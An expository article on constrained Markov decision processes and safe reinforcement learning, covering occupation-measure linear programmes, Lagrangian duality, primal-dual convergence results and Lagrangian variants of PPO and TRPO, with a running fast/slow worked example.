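# Constrained Markov decision processes and the FOCOPS method for safe policy optimisation

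## Rewards, costs and the constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty, in which the decision-maker must collect as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total of a separate cost under a fixed limit. Operations researchers developed the theory from the 1970s to the 1990s for queues, stock control and communication networks. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, later adopted the model for tasks such as robot control, where a manoeuvre that earns reward may also damage the robot or hurt someone nearby. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduced FOCOPS, an algorithm that trains neural networks on CMDPs far too large for the older exact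 methods.

### States, actions and returns

A constrained Markov decision process builds on the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which has rewards but no constraints. At each time step the environment is in some state s. For a walking robot, s might hold the positions and speeds of the joints. The agent, meaning the program in control, picks an action a, such as a set of motor torques. It receives a reward R(s, a), a single number, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Each episode starts in a state drawn from a distribution μ.

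A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every time step, and that rule depends only on the current state. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to one action in each state.

To compare policies one needs a single score. The usual choice is the discounted return

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

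where E is the average over all the episodes that π could produce and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

Four further quantities recur throughout the literature:

- The value V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s onwards under π.
- The action-value Q(s, a) is the same thing when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards.
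- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better a is than the policy's average action in that state. It is positive for better-than-average actions, and its average over the policy's own actions is zero.
- The state-visitation distribution d(s) gives the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s. Formally it is (1 − γ) times the sum over t of γᵗ times the probability of being in s at time t. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one.

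All four depend on π, and a superscript marks the policy where confusion could arise. In *Derman's book as inspiration*, a survey of exact methods for such problems, Kallenberg (2013) recalls the standard fact that an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. With a cost limit, an optimal policy may need to choose actions at random.

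### Adding a cost and a limit

A CMDP adds a cost function C(s, a) to the MDP, which assigns a cost to each step just as R assigns a reward. The cost return of a policy is

J_C(π) = E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γC(s₁, a₁) + γ²C(s₂, a₂) + … ],

and the designer sets a cost limit b. A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ b. The task is to find the feasible policy with the highest J(π). With several kinds of cost, each has its own function Cᵢ and its own limit bᵢ, and a feasible policy has to respect all of them. Replacing R by C in the definitions above gives a cost value, a cost action-value and a cost advantage. Since J_C is an average over episodes, a feasible policy may still run over b in a single episode.

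The starting distribution matters more in a constrained MDP than in an ordinary one. Kallenberg points out that a constrained problem in general has no policy that is best from every starting state at once. All starting states share one cost limit, so the best policy incurs cost from the starts where each unit adds the most reward and avoids it elsewhere. Changing how often each start occurs also changes the best way to distribute the cost.

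The smallest nontrivial example has one state and two actions. "Fast" gives reward 3 and cost 2 per step, while "slow" gives reward 1 and cost 0. The average cost per step may not exceed 1, which corresponds to a discounted limit of b = 100 when γ = 0.99. There are only two deterministic stationary policies. Always going fast breaks the limit, and always going slow uses none of the allowed cost but earns a reward of only 1 per step.

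### Why state a limit at all

A designer could avoid the constrained formulation by subtracting w times the cost from the reward at every step, for some fixed weight w, and then using any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues hold that constraints are the better way to express behaviour that an agent should avoid. They give little argument for this, but there is a fair case for it.

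Part of it is that people who run real systems often know what they can tolerate and can state it as a number. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) mentions absolute limits on how often a computer system crashes, on the average throughput of a subsystem and on the resources available to a specialised component. Kallenberg gives the example of a warehouse that minimises its costs while keeping its shortages below a given number. The weight w, by contrast, is an exchange rate between unlike things, such as metres walked and falls. Few designers know such a rate, so in practice they would have to guess one, train a policy, measure the resulting cost and guess again.

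The weight that works also depends on the rest of the reward. With w = 1.5 in the example, fast scores 3 − 1.5 × 2 = 0 and slow scores 1, so the agent goes slow and respects the limit. If the reward for going fast rises from 3 to 5, fast scores 5 − 1.5 × 2 = 2. The agent then always goes fast, and the average cost rises to twice the limit even though the penalty weight is the same. An explicit limit of 1 would not have needed adjusting.

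A constraint is not always better than a penalty. If reward and cost are both sums of money, the exchange rate is known and a penalty is the right model. A hard limit b would then forbid a slight excess even for an enormous gain, and it would not reward keeping the cost well below b. Some limits are also as arbitrary as any penalty weight. The two approaches are closely related, because many CMDP algorithms use a penalty weight, called a multiplier. The algorithm adjusts this weight until the cost meets the limit, so the designer doesn't have to.

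### Solving a small CMDP exactly

Kallenberg traces the study of constrained MDPs to a chapter in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*. The main tool was linear programming, the standard technique for maximising a linear function under linear constraints. In 1960, d'Epenoux, de Ghellinck and Manne had each shown how to use it to solve a kind of unconstrained MDP.

At first sight the problem looks far from linear. Changing the policy in one state changes how often the agent reaches every other state, so rewards depend on the policy's probabilities in a tangled way. The trick is to choose different unknowns. Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of time steps at which the agent is in state s and takes action a. These state-action frequencies also go by the name of occupation measure. Average reward is now the sum of x(s, a)R(s, a) over all pairs, which is linear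 in x, and average cost is linear in the same way. The programme is to maximise that average reward subject to four conditions:

- For every state s′, the share of time spent in s′ equals the share of steps that lead into it, which is the sum of P(s′|s, a)x(s, a) over all s and a.
- All the shares x(s, a) add up to 1.
- The average cost, the sum of x(s, a)C(s, a), is at most the limit.
- No share is negative.

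The first condition admits only frequencies that some policy could produce under the dynamics P. Once a solver has found the best x, the corresponding policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total share of time spent in s. In states that the solution never visits, it can take any action.

The discounted version has the same form. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) uses it with frequencies q(s, a), where q(s, a) is the expected discounted time spent on the pair (s, a), multiplied by 1 − γ. In the notation above, q(s, a) is d(s)π(a|s). The balance condition now accounts for the episode's start, so the share of s′ equals (1 − γ)μ(s′) plus γ times the flow into s′. The cost condition now requires the sum of q(s, a)C(s, a) to be at most (1 − γ)b.

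The example has only one state, so the balance condition holds automatically. If p is the share of fast steps, the average reward is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p and the average cost is 2p. Reward grows with p, but the cost limit of 1 means p can be at most 1/2. The best policy therefore goes fast half the time and slow half the time, for an average reward of 2 and an average cost of 1. This reward is double that of the only feasible deterministic stationary policy, which always goes slow.

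### How much randomness the best policy needs

CMDPs with more than one state can also require a coin toss, but they need little randomisation. A linear programme that has an optimum has one at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints (not counting the requirement that no unknown be negative). The discounted programme has one balance equation per state and one inequality per cost limit. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one action with positive frequency, so with M cost limits, at most M additional actions can have positive frequency across all states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves a version of this result for problems with countably many states and compact sets of actions. It shows that if any feasible policy exists, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more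 actions than a deterministic one.

In 1985 Beutler and Ross reached the single-limit result by a different method. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, had called linear programming the only technique he knew for constrained problems. Beutler and Ross instead attached a multiplier to the cost, which turned the constrained problem into a family of ordinary MDPs. They assumed that under every deterministic policy the system can reach one particular state from all the others. In the main case, where the best unconstrained policy exceeds the limit and some other policy keeps the cost strictly below it, they proved that the optimum is either a deterministic policy or a mixture of two, with a biased coin deciding between them at each step. A note added in proof adds that the agent has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. Keith Ross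 also co-wrote the FOCOPS paper thirty-five years later.

A deterministic policy can sometimes match the mixture if it is allowed to depend on the past. An agent that alternates between fast and slow steps also averages reward 2 at cost 1, but its policy is not stationary, because it has to remember its last action. No deterministic *stationary* policy does as well as the mixture. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) studies round-robin policies of this kind for average-reward problems. With discounting at γ = 0.99, an alternating policy that starts on a fast step slightly exceeds the limit, because 50.25% of the discounted weight falls on fast steps.

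For average rewards, there may be no optimal stationary policy, even among randomised ones. Kallenberg gives an example with three states. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per step and cannot be left, while the other states give no reward. From state 1 the agent must move to state 2 or state 3, and in state 3 it may stay or move to state 2. Episodes start in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 4/16, 3/16 and 9/16, and the long-run share of time in state 2 must lie between 1/4 and 1/2. Sending every episode that starts in state 1 to state 2 yields a share of 7/16. The optimal policy adds the 1/16 needed to reach the upper limit by leaving state 3 with probability 1/9 on the first step and never after that. No stationary policy can do this, because any fixed positive probability of leaving state 3 eventually brings every episode to state 2, which raises the share to 1.

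Discounting removes the difficulty, because episodes that leave state 3 very late hardly count. Kallenberg confirms that discounted problems with extra constraints always have a stationary optimal policy. This suits reinforcement learning, where problems are usually discounted and a neural network policy is normally a stationary randomised rule.

Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* brought these strands together, and later papers cite it as the standard reference. Routledge, its current publisher, describes a single controller that has several objectives, such as low delay, low loss and high throughput, and minimises one cost while keeping the others within limits.

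### When the table of states is too large

Linear programming requires the transition probabilities P and one unknown for every state-action pair. A robot simulator does not provide these probabilities, and it has too many states to list. Even a crude grid with ten levels for each of seventeen joint readings would have 10¹⁷ states. The learner therefore has to work from sampled episodes, and its policy has to generalise from states the learner has seen to new ones. Today the policy π_θ is a neural network with parameters θ that takes in a state and outputs action probabilities.

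The basic way to improve such a policy is the policy gradient. The gradient of J with respect to θ is

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a|s) ],

with states drawn from the policy's own visitation distribution and actions from the policy itself. An algorithm runs the current policy for a while, estimates the advantage of each action taken, and shifts θ so that better-than-average actions become more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. Then it throws the data away and collects fresh episodes with the new policy.

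In the example, the policy that goes fast with probability p = 0.5 has an average reward of 2 per step. There is only one state, so the choice of action does not affect the future. The advantage of fast is therefore 3 − 2 = +1 and that of slow is 1 − 2 = −1, so a gradient step raises p.

The advantages are estimated for the old policy on the states it visited, so a large change in θ can lead the agent into states where the estimates are worthless. If the policy collapses, it then gathers poor data from which to recover. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that keeping each update local makes training steadier and need fewer samples. This requires a measure of distance between policies. Distance between parameter values is a bad measure, since a tiny change in some weights can alter behaviour drastically while a large change in others does nothing.

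The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions f and g over the same actions,

D_KL(f ‖ g) = sum over a of f(a) log( f(a)/g(a) ).

The divergence is zero when f and g agree and positive otherwise. Moving from a 50/50 policy to a 60/40 one gives a divergence of 0.02, and moving to 90/10 gives 0.37. The order of the two arguments matters, and swapping them in the 90/10 case gives 0.51. For policies over many states, one averages the divergence over the states that the old policy visits.

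Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, turns this into a rule. Each update maximises the expected advantage of the new policy's actions in states visited by the old policy, while keeping the average KL divergence between the two policies at or below δ. The policies within that limit form the trust region. With δ = 0.01, a single update in the example can raise p from 0.50 to about 0.57. For a neural network, TRPO solves the problem approximately, using a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. The coefficients of the quadratic form the Fisher information matrix. This matrix has a row and a column for every network parameter, so TRPO uses an iterative method (conjugate gradients) instead of inverting it directly. A final line search shrinks the step until the actual divergence is within δ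 and the actual objective has improved.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman published with a different set of co-authors in 2017, gets a similar effect with plain gradient descent. Let r be the ratio π_θ(a|s)/π_old(a|s), which says how much more likely the new policy makes an action than the old one did. PPO maximises the average of

min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where "clip" cuts r off at the ends of the interval and ε is often 0.2. For an action with positive advantage, the objective stops growing once r passes 1.2, and the gradient from that sample vanishes. For an action with negative advantage the same happens once r falls below 0.8. The algorithm can then take many small steps on one batch of data with little incentive to wander off. Clipping is a looser guard than a trust region: it removes the reward for going further without forbidding it, and samples from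 other states, which share the same network, can still drag r outside the interval.

Both algorithms limit how far a policy moves in one update, but neither accounts for cost. Starting from the example's optimal half-and-half policy, PPO's objective with ε = 0.2 favours raising the probability of going fast to 0.6, which gives an average reward of 2.2 at an average cost of 1.2. Further updates move the policy towards always going fast, where the average cost is twice the limit.

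## The Lagrangian and its dual problem

A reward-seeking algorithm stops drifting towards costly behaviour once cost carries a high enough price. The Lagrangian puts that price into the objective. For a policy π and a cost multiplier ν ≥ 0 it is

L(π, ν) = J(π) − ν (J_C(π) − b).

L subtracts ν for each unit by which a policy's cost exceeds the limit b, and adds ν for each unit by which it falls below. For a fixed ν, the term νb is constant, so maximising L over policies means solving an ordinary MDP whose reward is the original reward minus ν times the cost.

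For a fixed policy, the smallest value of L over all ν ≥ 0 is J(π) if the policy is feasible. If it is not, L falls without bound as ν grows. The CMDP is therefore the problem of maximising, over policies, the minimum of L over multipliers. The dual problem reverses the order. Its dual function is

D(ν) = max over π of L(π, ν),

and the task is to find the ν ≥ 0 that makes D smallest.

Let J* be the return of the best feasible policy. That policy has J_C − b ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least J* for every ν ≥ 0. D(ν) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, so it is an upper bound on J*. This property is called weak duality. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such bound and J*, and strong duality means that this gap is zero.

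In the fast/slow example, with the reward, cost and limit measured per step, the Lagrangian is 3 − ν(2 − 1) for going fast and 1 + ν for going slow. The dual function is D(ν) = max(3 − 2ν, 1) + ν.

| ν | Best response | Reward | Cost | D(ν) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fast | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | always fast | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | any policy | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | always slow | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
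| 2 | always slow | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The minimum is 2, at ν = 1. Linear programming gave the same value for the constrained optimum, so the gap is zero here. The optimal multiplier, ν* = 1, is the rate at which the best reward increases with the cost limit. If the limit were x instead of 1, the best reward would be 1 + x for any x up to 2.

### Slack, and what the multiplier leaves open

Most results in this area assume Slater's condition: some policy keeps its cost return strictly below b, by a margin ξ > 0. Going slow does so in the example, with ξ = 1 per step. The condition puts a ceiling on the optimal multiplier. By strong duality J* = D(ν*), and D(ν*) is at least the Lagrangian of the policy with slack, which is at least its return plus ν*ξ. Hence

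ν* ≤ (J* − return of the policy with slack) / ξ.

The example gives (2 − 1)/1 = 1, which is the true value. If the limit were 0, no policy would have any slack and every ν from 1 upwards would be optimal. An algorithm that adjusted ν in proportion to the excess cost could then never lower it, because the excess would never be negative.

At the optimum, ν*(J_C − b) = 0, a condition called complementary slackness. Either the best policy's cost J_C equals the limit b, or the limit does not bind and ν* = 0, so cost is not penalised. With a limit of 3 per step, for example, always going fast is feasible and ν* = 0.

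Even when ν* is known, maximising the Lagrangian may not solve the constrained problem. In the example, when ν < 1, the best response is always to go fast, which incurs twice the permitted cost. When ν > 1, it is always to go slow, which leaves the allowance unused. At ν = 1, both actions have a reward of 1 after subtracting the cost penalty, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including the one that always goes fast. Training on this reward therefore does not favour an even mix of the two actions. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) warns against treating the problem as a standard MDP even at the optimal multiplier, an error known as the scalarization fallacy. Feasibility and complementary slackness must be imposed as separate conditions to single out p = 1/2.

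### Why the gap is zero

Textbook strong duality requires a convex problem, meaning one that maximises a concave objective over a convex feasible set. CMDPs are generally not convex when the unknowns are action probabilities. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses "forward" in two successive states, and ignore discounting. Always going forward earns 1 and never going forward earns 0. Averaging the two policies state by state gives a policy that goes forward with probability 1/2 each time. Its expected return is 1/4, which is less than 1/2, the average of the two original returns, so the return is not concave in the policy. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) construct a CMDP whose feasible set is also not convex.

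Occupation measures, the state-action frequencies of the linear programme, avoid this difficulty. Only the forward-going robot ever reaches the second state, so averaging the two robots' frequencies gives a policy that goes forward with probability 1/2 in the first state and probability 1 in the second. This policy earns 1/2, the average of the two robots' returns.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove strong duality by treating the best achievable return as a function of the cost limit. Because the set of occupation measures is convex, mixing those of the best policies for two different limits gives the occupation measure of some policy. Reward and cost are linear in the occupation measure, so this policy's cost meets the mixed limit and its return is the same mixture of the two returns. The best policy for the mixed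 limit does at least as well, so the best return is a concave function of the limit. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, concavity and Slater's condition together imply strong duality. The result requires bounded rewards and costs and a policy class that contains every distribution over actions. Altman's monograph already contained the result for finite state spaces. Paternain and colleagues state it for continuous states and actions, which is the case that matters in robotics.

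The argument requires all policies to face the same dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in a range and the policy has to do well in the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive, and it vanishes when the range shrinks to a point. This is plausibly because the worst case differs between policies, so one shared set of frequencies no longer describes them all.

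Within the standard model, though, CMDPs are hard because of the difficulty in the table's middle row, not because they are non-convex. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers non-convexity as a possible reason for the failures of learning with weighted rewards, but rules it out because the duality gap is zero.

### What a neural network adds to the gap

A neural network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every policy. Suppose it can match any policy to within ε_π, meaning that in every state the absolute differences in action probability sum to at most ε_π. The mismatch applies at every step, and one might fear that it compounds. Paternain and colleagues show that the occupation measures differ by at most ε_π/(1 − γ). It follows that the optimum of the network's dual problem lies no more than

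(B + ν′B_C) ε_π / (1 − γ)

below J*, where B and B_C bound the size of the reward and cost per step and ν′ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With the example's numbers, γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.01, this is (3 + 1 × 2) × 1 = 5, against an optimal discounted return of 200.

They illustrate the effect on a small grid, where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route uses the unsafe bridge, and the constraint requires the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. Merging neighbouring cells, which forces the policy to treat them alike, widened the gap. With the coarsest grouping, the agent never learned a working policy.

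ε_π may not be small for the networks used in practice. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks for continuous control output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Suppose "fast" and "slow" were the two ends of a continuous range of speeds, and the best policy chose each end half the time. A bell curve cannot put half its weight on each end and none in between, and adding layers to the network does not change this.

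### Gradient steps on both sides

D is a maximum of functions that are linear in ν, so it is convex whatever the policy problem looks like. Its slope at ν is b minus the cost return of the best response. This suggests dual descent:

1. For the current ν, train a policy to maximise L(π, ν).
2. Measure its cost return and set ν to max(0, ν + η(J_C − b)), where η is a step size.
3. Repeat.

Paternain and colleagues prove that D(ν) gets close to J* in a number of steps inversely proportional to the chosen error tolerance. The remaining error depends on the step size, the network's ε_π and δ_L, the largest amount by which training in step 1 can fall short of the true maximum. On the grid, using an exact shortest-path solver in step 1 effectively closed the gap, while using a single policy gradient step instead closed it more slowly.

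The guarantee covers the value of D but not the policy. When the procedure runs on fast and slow with η = 0.3, starting at ν = 0, the multiplier rises through 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.2, then alternates between 0.9 and 1.2 forever. D is 2.1 at one of these values and 2.2 at the other, both near the optimum of 2. But the policy alternates between always fast and always slow, and neither is a good solution.

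Training a policy to completion for each multiplier is also expensive. Primal-dual methods take one policy step and one multiplier step at a time:

θ ← θ + η₁ ∇(J − νJ_C),  ν ← max(0, ν + η₂(J_C − b)).

Ding and colleagues analysed a version of this in 2022 under the name NPG-PD. It replaces the plain gradient with the natural policy gradient, which is the gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix familiar from TRPO. It also caps ν at a value that Slater's condition supplies. If the policy has one free parameter per state-action pair and converts the parameters into probabilities with the softmax function, the step has a closed form:

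π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp( η₁ (A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ) ).

Actions whose reward advantage exceeds their priced cost advantage gain probability, and the others lose it. The FOCOPS update has the same exponential shape.

Ding and colleagues proved convergence to the global optimum for this tabular case, assuming exact gradients, Slater's condition, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1. After T iterations, the average shortfall in return is at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T), and the average violation also shrinks as 1/√T. Neither bound depends on the number of states. Their bound for plain gradient steps on the action probabilities shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4) and grows with the numbers of states and actions.

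The constants in the bound are large. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the shortfall is 70,000/√T, while no return can exceed 100. Guaranteeing a shortfall of 1 would take about five billion iterations. Practical runs are far shorter, so the theorem is better evidence that the shortfall shrinks with more iterations than that it is small in any particular run.

### Averages and the last policy

These bounds prove convergence only for the average over all the policies produced along the way. Ding and colleagues show that each policy step improves J − νJ_C at the current multiplier, but neither return nor cost has to improve by itself.

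The example again shows how far the two can diverge. With suitable step sizes, each update adds 1 − ν to the log-odds of going fast and half the excess cost to ν, starting from p = 0.5 and ν = 0. After four updates ν has just passed 1, the right value, but the agent is going fast 96% of the time. The multiplier keeps rising, and p falls below 0.5 only at the ninth update, when ν is about 2.8. The agent then goes slow most of the time while ν comes back down. The pair spirals outwards until the bounds on ν contain it, whereas with infinitesimal steps it would circle the solution for ever.

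Someone who trains a controller normally keeps one network, usually the last, and its cost depends on where in the cycle training stopped. Averaging the networks' parameters does not help, because the resulting policy is not the average of the individual policies. Storing every network and drawing one at random for each episode would give the right expected cost, but in the alternating case half the episodes would run at twice the limit. If training takes place on a physical robot, each overshoot during training also has real consequences that later caution does not undo.

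Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, measure constraint violation in two ways. Soft violation is the sum of J_C − b over all episodes, or zero if that sum is negative, so cautious episodes offset reckless ones. Hard violation is the sum of only the positive values of J_C − b. Suppose an agent alternates between always fast and always slow, with discounted cost returns of 200 and 0 against a limit of 100. Over an even number K of episodes, its soft violation is zero and its hard violation is 50K. Soft violation is the right measure for a budget such as monthly energy use, but it is hard to defend for collisions.

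In 2023 Ding and colleagues proposed two algorithms whose last policy provably converges. The first, RPG-PD, adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic term in ν, both with weight τ. The bonus removes the indifference at ν = 1, so each multiplier has exactly one best policy. With τ = 0.08, the value in their experiment, the best response in the example changes smoothly from 90% fast at ν = 0.91 to 10% fast at ν = 1.09. The quadratic term makes the updates converge to a cost return of b + τν, slightly over the limit, but the designer can compensate by aiming for a slightly stricter limit. RPG-PD needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ iterations for its last policy to come within ε of the optimum in both return and cost, compared with 1/ε² for the averages of NPG-PD. At ε = 0.1 that is a million iterations compared with a hundred, ignoring constant factors.

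Their second algorithm, OPG-PD, keeps two copies of the policy and the multiplier. One copy predicts where the next step will lead, and the other moves along the gradient measured at the predicted point, which damps the circling. The number of iterations then grows only with the square of log(1/ε). The theorem assumes that all optimal policies visit the states equally often and that every state has a positive probability of starting an episode. It also requires tiny steps, at most about 10⁻⁷ when γ = 0.99 and there are two actions.

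The paper's experiment used a step size of 0.1 for all four methods. NPG-PD's final policy exceeded the limit. OPG-PD met it with the highest return, and RPG-PD met it with a slightly lower return. A controller-style multiplier update, of the kind the next section describes, barely oscillated but ended with a return far below the best. The shared step size may not have suited all four methods equally, so their ranking matters less than NPG-PD's failure to meet the limit.

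### How much data a CMDP needs

These iteration counts assume exact gradients, but a learner has to estimate gradients from episodes. For NPG-PD, Ding and colleagues bound the number of sampled trajectories by order 1/ε⁴, which improves on the 1/ε⁶ in their earlier analysis.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, nearly settle the question for small problems. They consider episodes of H steps with |S| states and |A| actions, costs between 0 and 1, and unknown transition probabilities. Their algorithm estimates the probabilities from counts and updates the estimates whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair doubles. To encourage exploration, it raises the rewards and lowers the costs of rarely tried pairs. It then runs primal-dual updates in the estimated model and follows a mixture of the resulting policies.

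If the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, about |S||A|H³/ε² episodes suffice, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better even without a constraint, so the constraint does not raise the number of episodes needed beyond those factors. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number rises by a factor of H²/ξ², to about |S||A|H⁵/(ε²ξ²), where ξ is now the largest slack any policy achieves. In episodes of 100 steps, this factor is 4 when the safest policy stays 50 below the limit and 10,000 when it stays only 1 below. A matching lower bound exists for a closely related discounted problem, which suggests that a strict limit does require more episodes. The dependence on slack makes sense because the learner has to aim below b by more than its estimation error, and a narrow feasible region leaves little room for that.

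Both counts grow with the number of states, so they are too large for the robot with 10¹⁷ grid cells. Zhou and colleagues avoid the table by assuming that the transition probability P(s′|s, a) is an inner product of two short vectors, one depending on (s, a) and one on s′, which the learner must discover from data. Over K rounds, the total regret (lost return) and the soft violation of the recommended policies both grow as √K, so their averages per round tend to zero. But the agent has to try random actions to learn the vectors, and counting those actions raises the rate to K^(3/4). Under the hard measure, the corresponding rate for the policies the agent actually runs is K^(7/8), barely below linear. Zhou and colleagues state that these bounds do not make individual episodes safe during learning.

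### Which assumptions fail for deep networks

Slater's condition is the least troublesome assumption, since a robot that stands still usually incurs almost no cost. But the cap on ν in NPG-PD depends on ξ, which designers seldom know, and a network may be unable to represent the safe policy.

The assumption that the policy class is complete fails outright. Ding and colleagues note that strong duality need not hold once a parametrised class leaves out some policies. For log-linear policies, which apply the softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features, their bounds have two extra terms that more iterations do not remove. One comes from estimating action-values with finite data, and the other measures how badly the fitted values carry over to the states that the optimal policy visits. With γ = 0.99, the bound on return multiplies the square roots of these errors by at least 20,000. Their guarantee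 for the last-iterate version of RPG-PD requires both errors to be of order ε⁸, or about 10⁻⁸ for an accuracy of 0.1. They suggest that a rich class such as wide neural networks can make the second error very small, but nobody measures that error in a robot simulation.

Near-exact maximisation is just as doubtful. Returns are bounded, so the δ_L of Paternain and colleagues always exists, but gradient descent on a deep network does not guarantee that it is small. Coverage is also a problem, because OPG-PD needs every state to be a possible starting state, while a simulated robot begins each episode in nearly the same pose. Zhou and colleagues need a finite model class that contains the true dynamics. They tested a neural network approximation of their method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with costs, but their theorems do not apply to it.

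FOCOPS also lacked theoretical guarantees as of 2022, according to Ding and colleagues, as did constrained policy optimization (CPO), the trust-region algorithm that FOCOPS was designed to improve on. They saw some hope of guarantees for CPO, because a TRPO update with a small step is close to a natural gradient step.

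## Updating the multiplier during training

The convergence proofs do not cover deep networks, but practitioners still train them with primal-dual methods. The two standard algorithms are PPO-Lagrangian (PPO-L) and TRPO-Lagrangian (TRPO-L), which add an adaptive cost multiplier to PPO and TRPO. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, called the Lagrangian approach perhaps the most commonly used constrained algorithm. They found that it repeatedly exceeds the cost limit during training and traced the problem to the update rule for ν.

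### PPO-L and TRPO-L

One iteration of either algorithm goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, recording the reward and cost of every step.
2. Average the total cost per episode to estimate the cost return J_C.
3. Move the multiplier by the usual rule, setting ν to max(0, ν + η(J_C − b)).
4. Update two value networks, one for reward and one for cost, and use them to estimate the advantages A(s, a) and A_C(s, a) of the recorded actions.
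5. Improve the policy with PPO or TRPO, using A − νA_C in place of A.

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. At ν = 0.5 its combined advantage is +0.5, so the update makes it more likely. At ν = 1 the combined advantage is −1, and the same action becomes less likely.

Stooke and colleagues keep separate value networks for reward and cost because ν can change quickly, and a single network trained on reward minus ν times cost would be out of date after every change. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + ν, since a large multiplier would otherwise produce a huge policy step. With ν = 9, reward gets a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9. Their episodes all end after 1,000 steps, so they apply the limit to the undiscounted total cost.

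Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018, also updates ν by gradient steps but uses a single value network for the penalised reward. Its convergence proof requires two time scales, with ν changing much more slowly than the policy so that the policy has nearly settled on its best response whenever ν changes. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may therefore run many policies that exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

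The user must choose the step size η and the starting value of ν by hand. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, the results are sensitive to both. If either is large, the agent may earn little reward, and if both are small, it may violate the constraint.

### Fixed and learned multipliers

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues tested how much the value of ν matters by training PPO agents with the multiplier held fixed (*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They used four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. A simple robot that can turn and drive on a flat surface had to circle an area, reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. For each task they tried a wide range of multipliers, such as 25 values between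 0 and 8 for the button task, and trained for ten million steps with ten random seeds. They then plotted the return and cost over the last 5% of training against ν.

The multiplier at which cost crosses the limit differs from task to task, and raising it further keeps reducing the return. Only multipliers close to this value give a high return within the limit, and Spoor and colleagues found no rule of thumb for guessing it. Some of the variation comes from the scale of the rewards, which the study did not adjust to a common size. If every reward were ten times larger, the right multiplier would be ten times larger too.

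When Spoor and colleagues varied the cost limit, return rose almost linearly with cost, which may explain the sensitivity. The fast/slow example has the same property, and there the best response jumps from one extreme to the other at ν = 1. A network trained for a limited time would probably show a steep slope instead of a sudden jump. The researchers leave open whether the linear relationship comes from the way these tasks define reward and cost.

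They also trained PPO-L on the same tasks, starting from ν = 0.001 with η = 0.035. It ended with about the same return and cost as the best fixed multiplier on the circle and goal tasks, and with a higher return on the button and push tasks. So on these four tasks, learning the multiplier removed the need to search over fixed values without reducing return.

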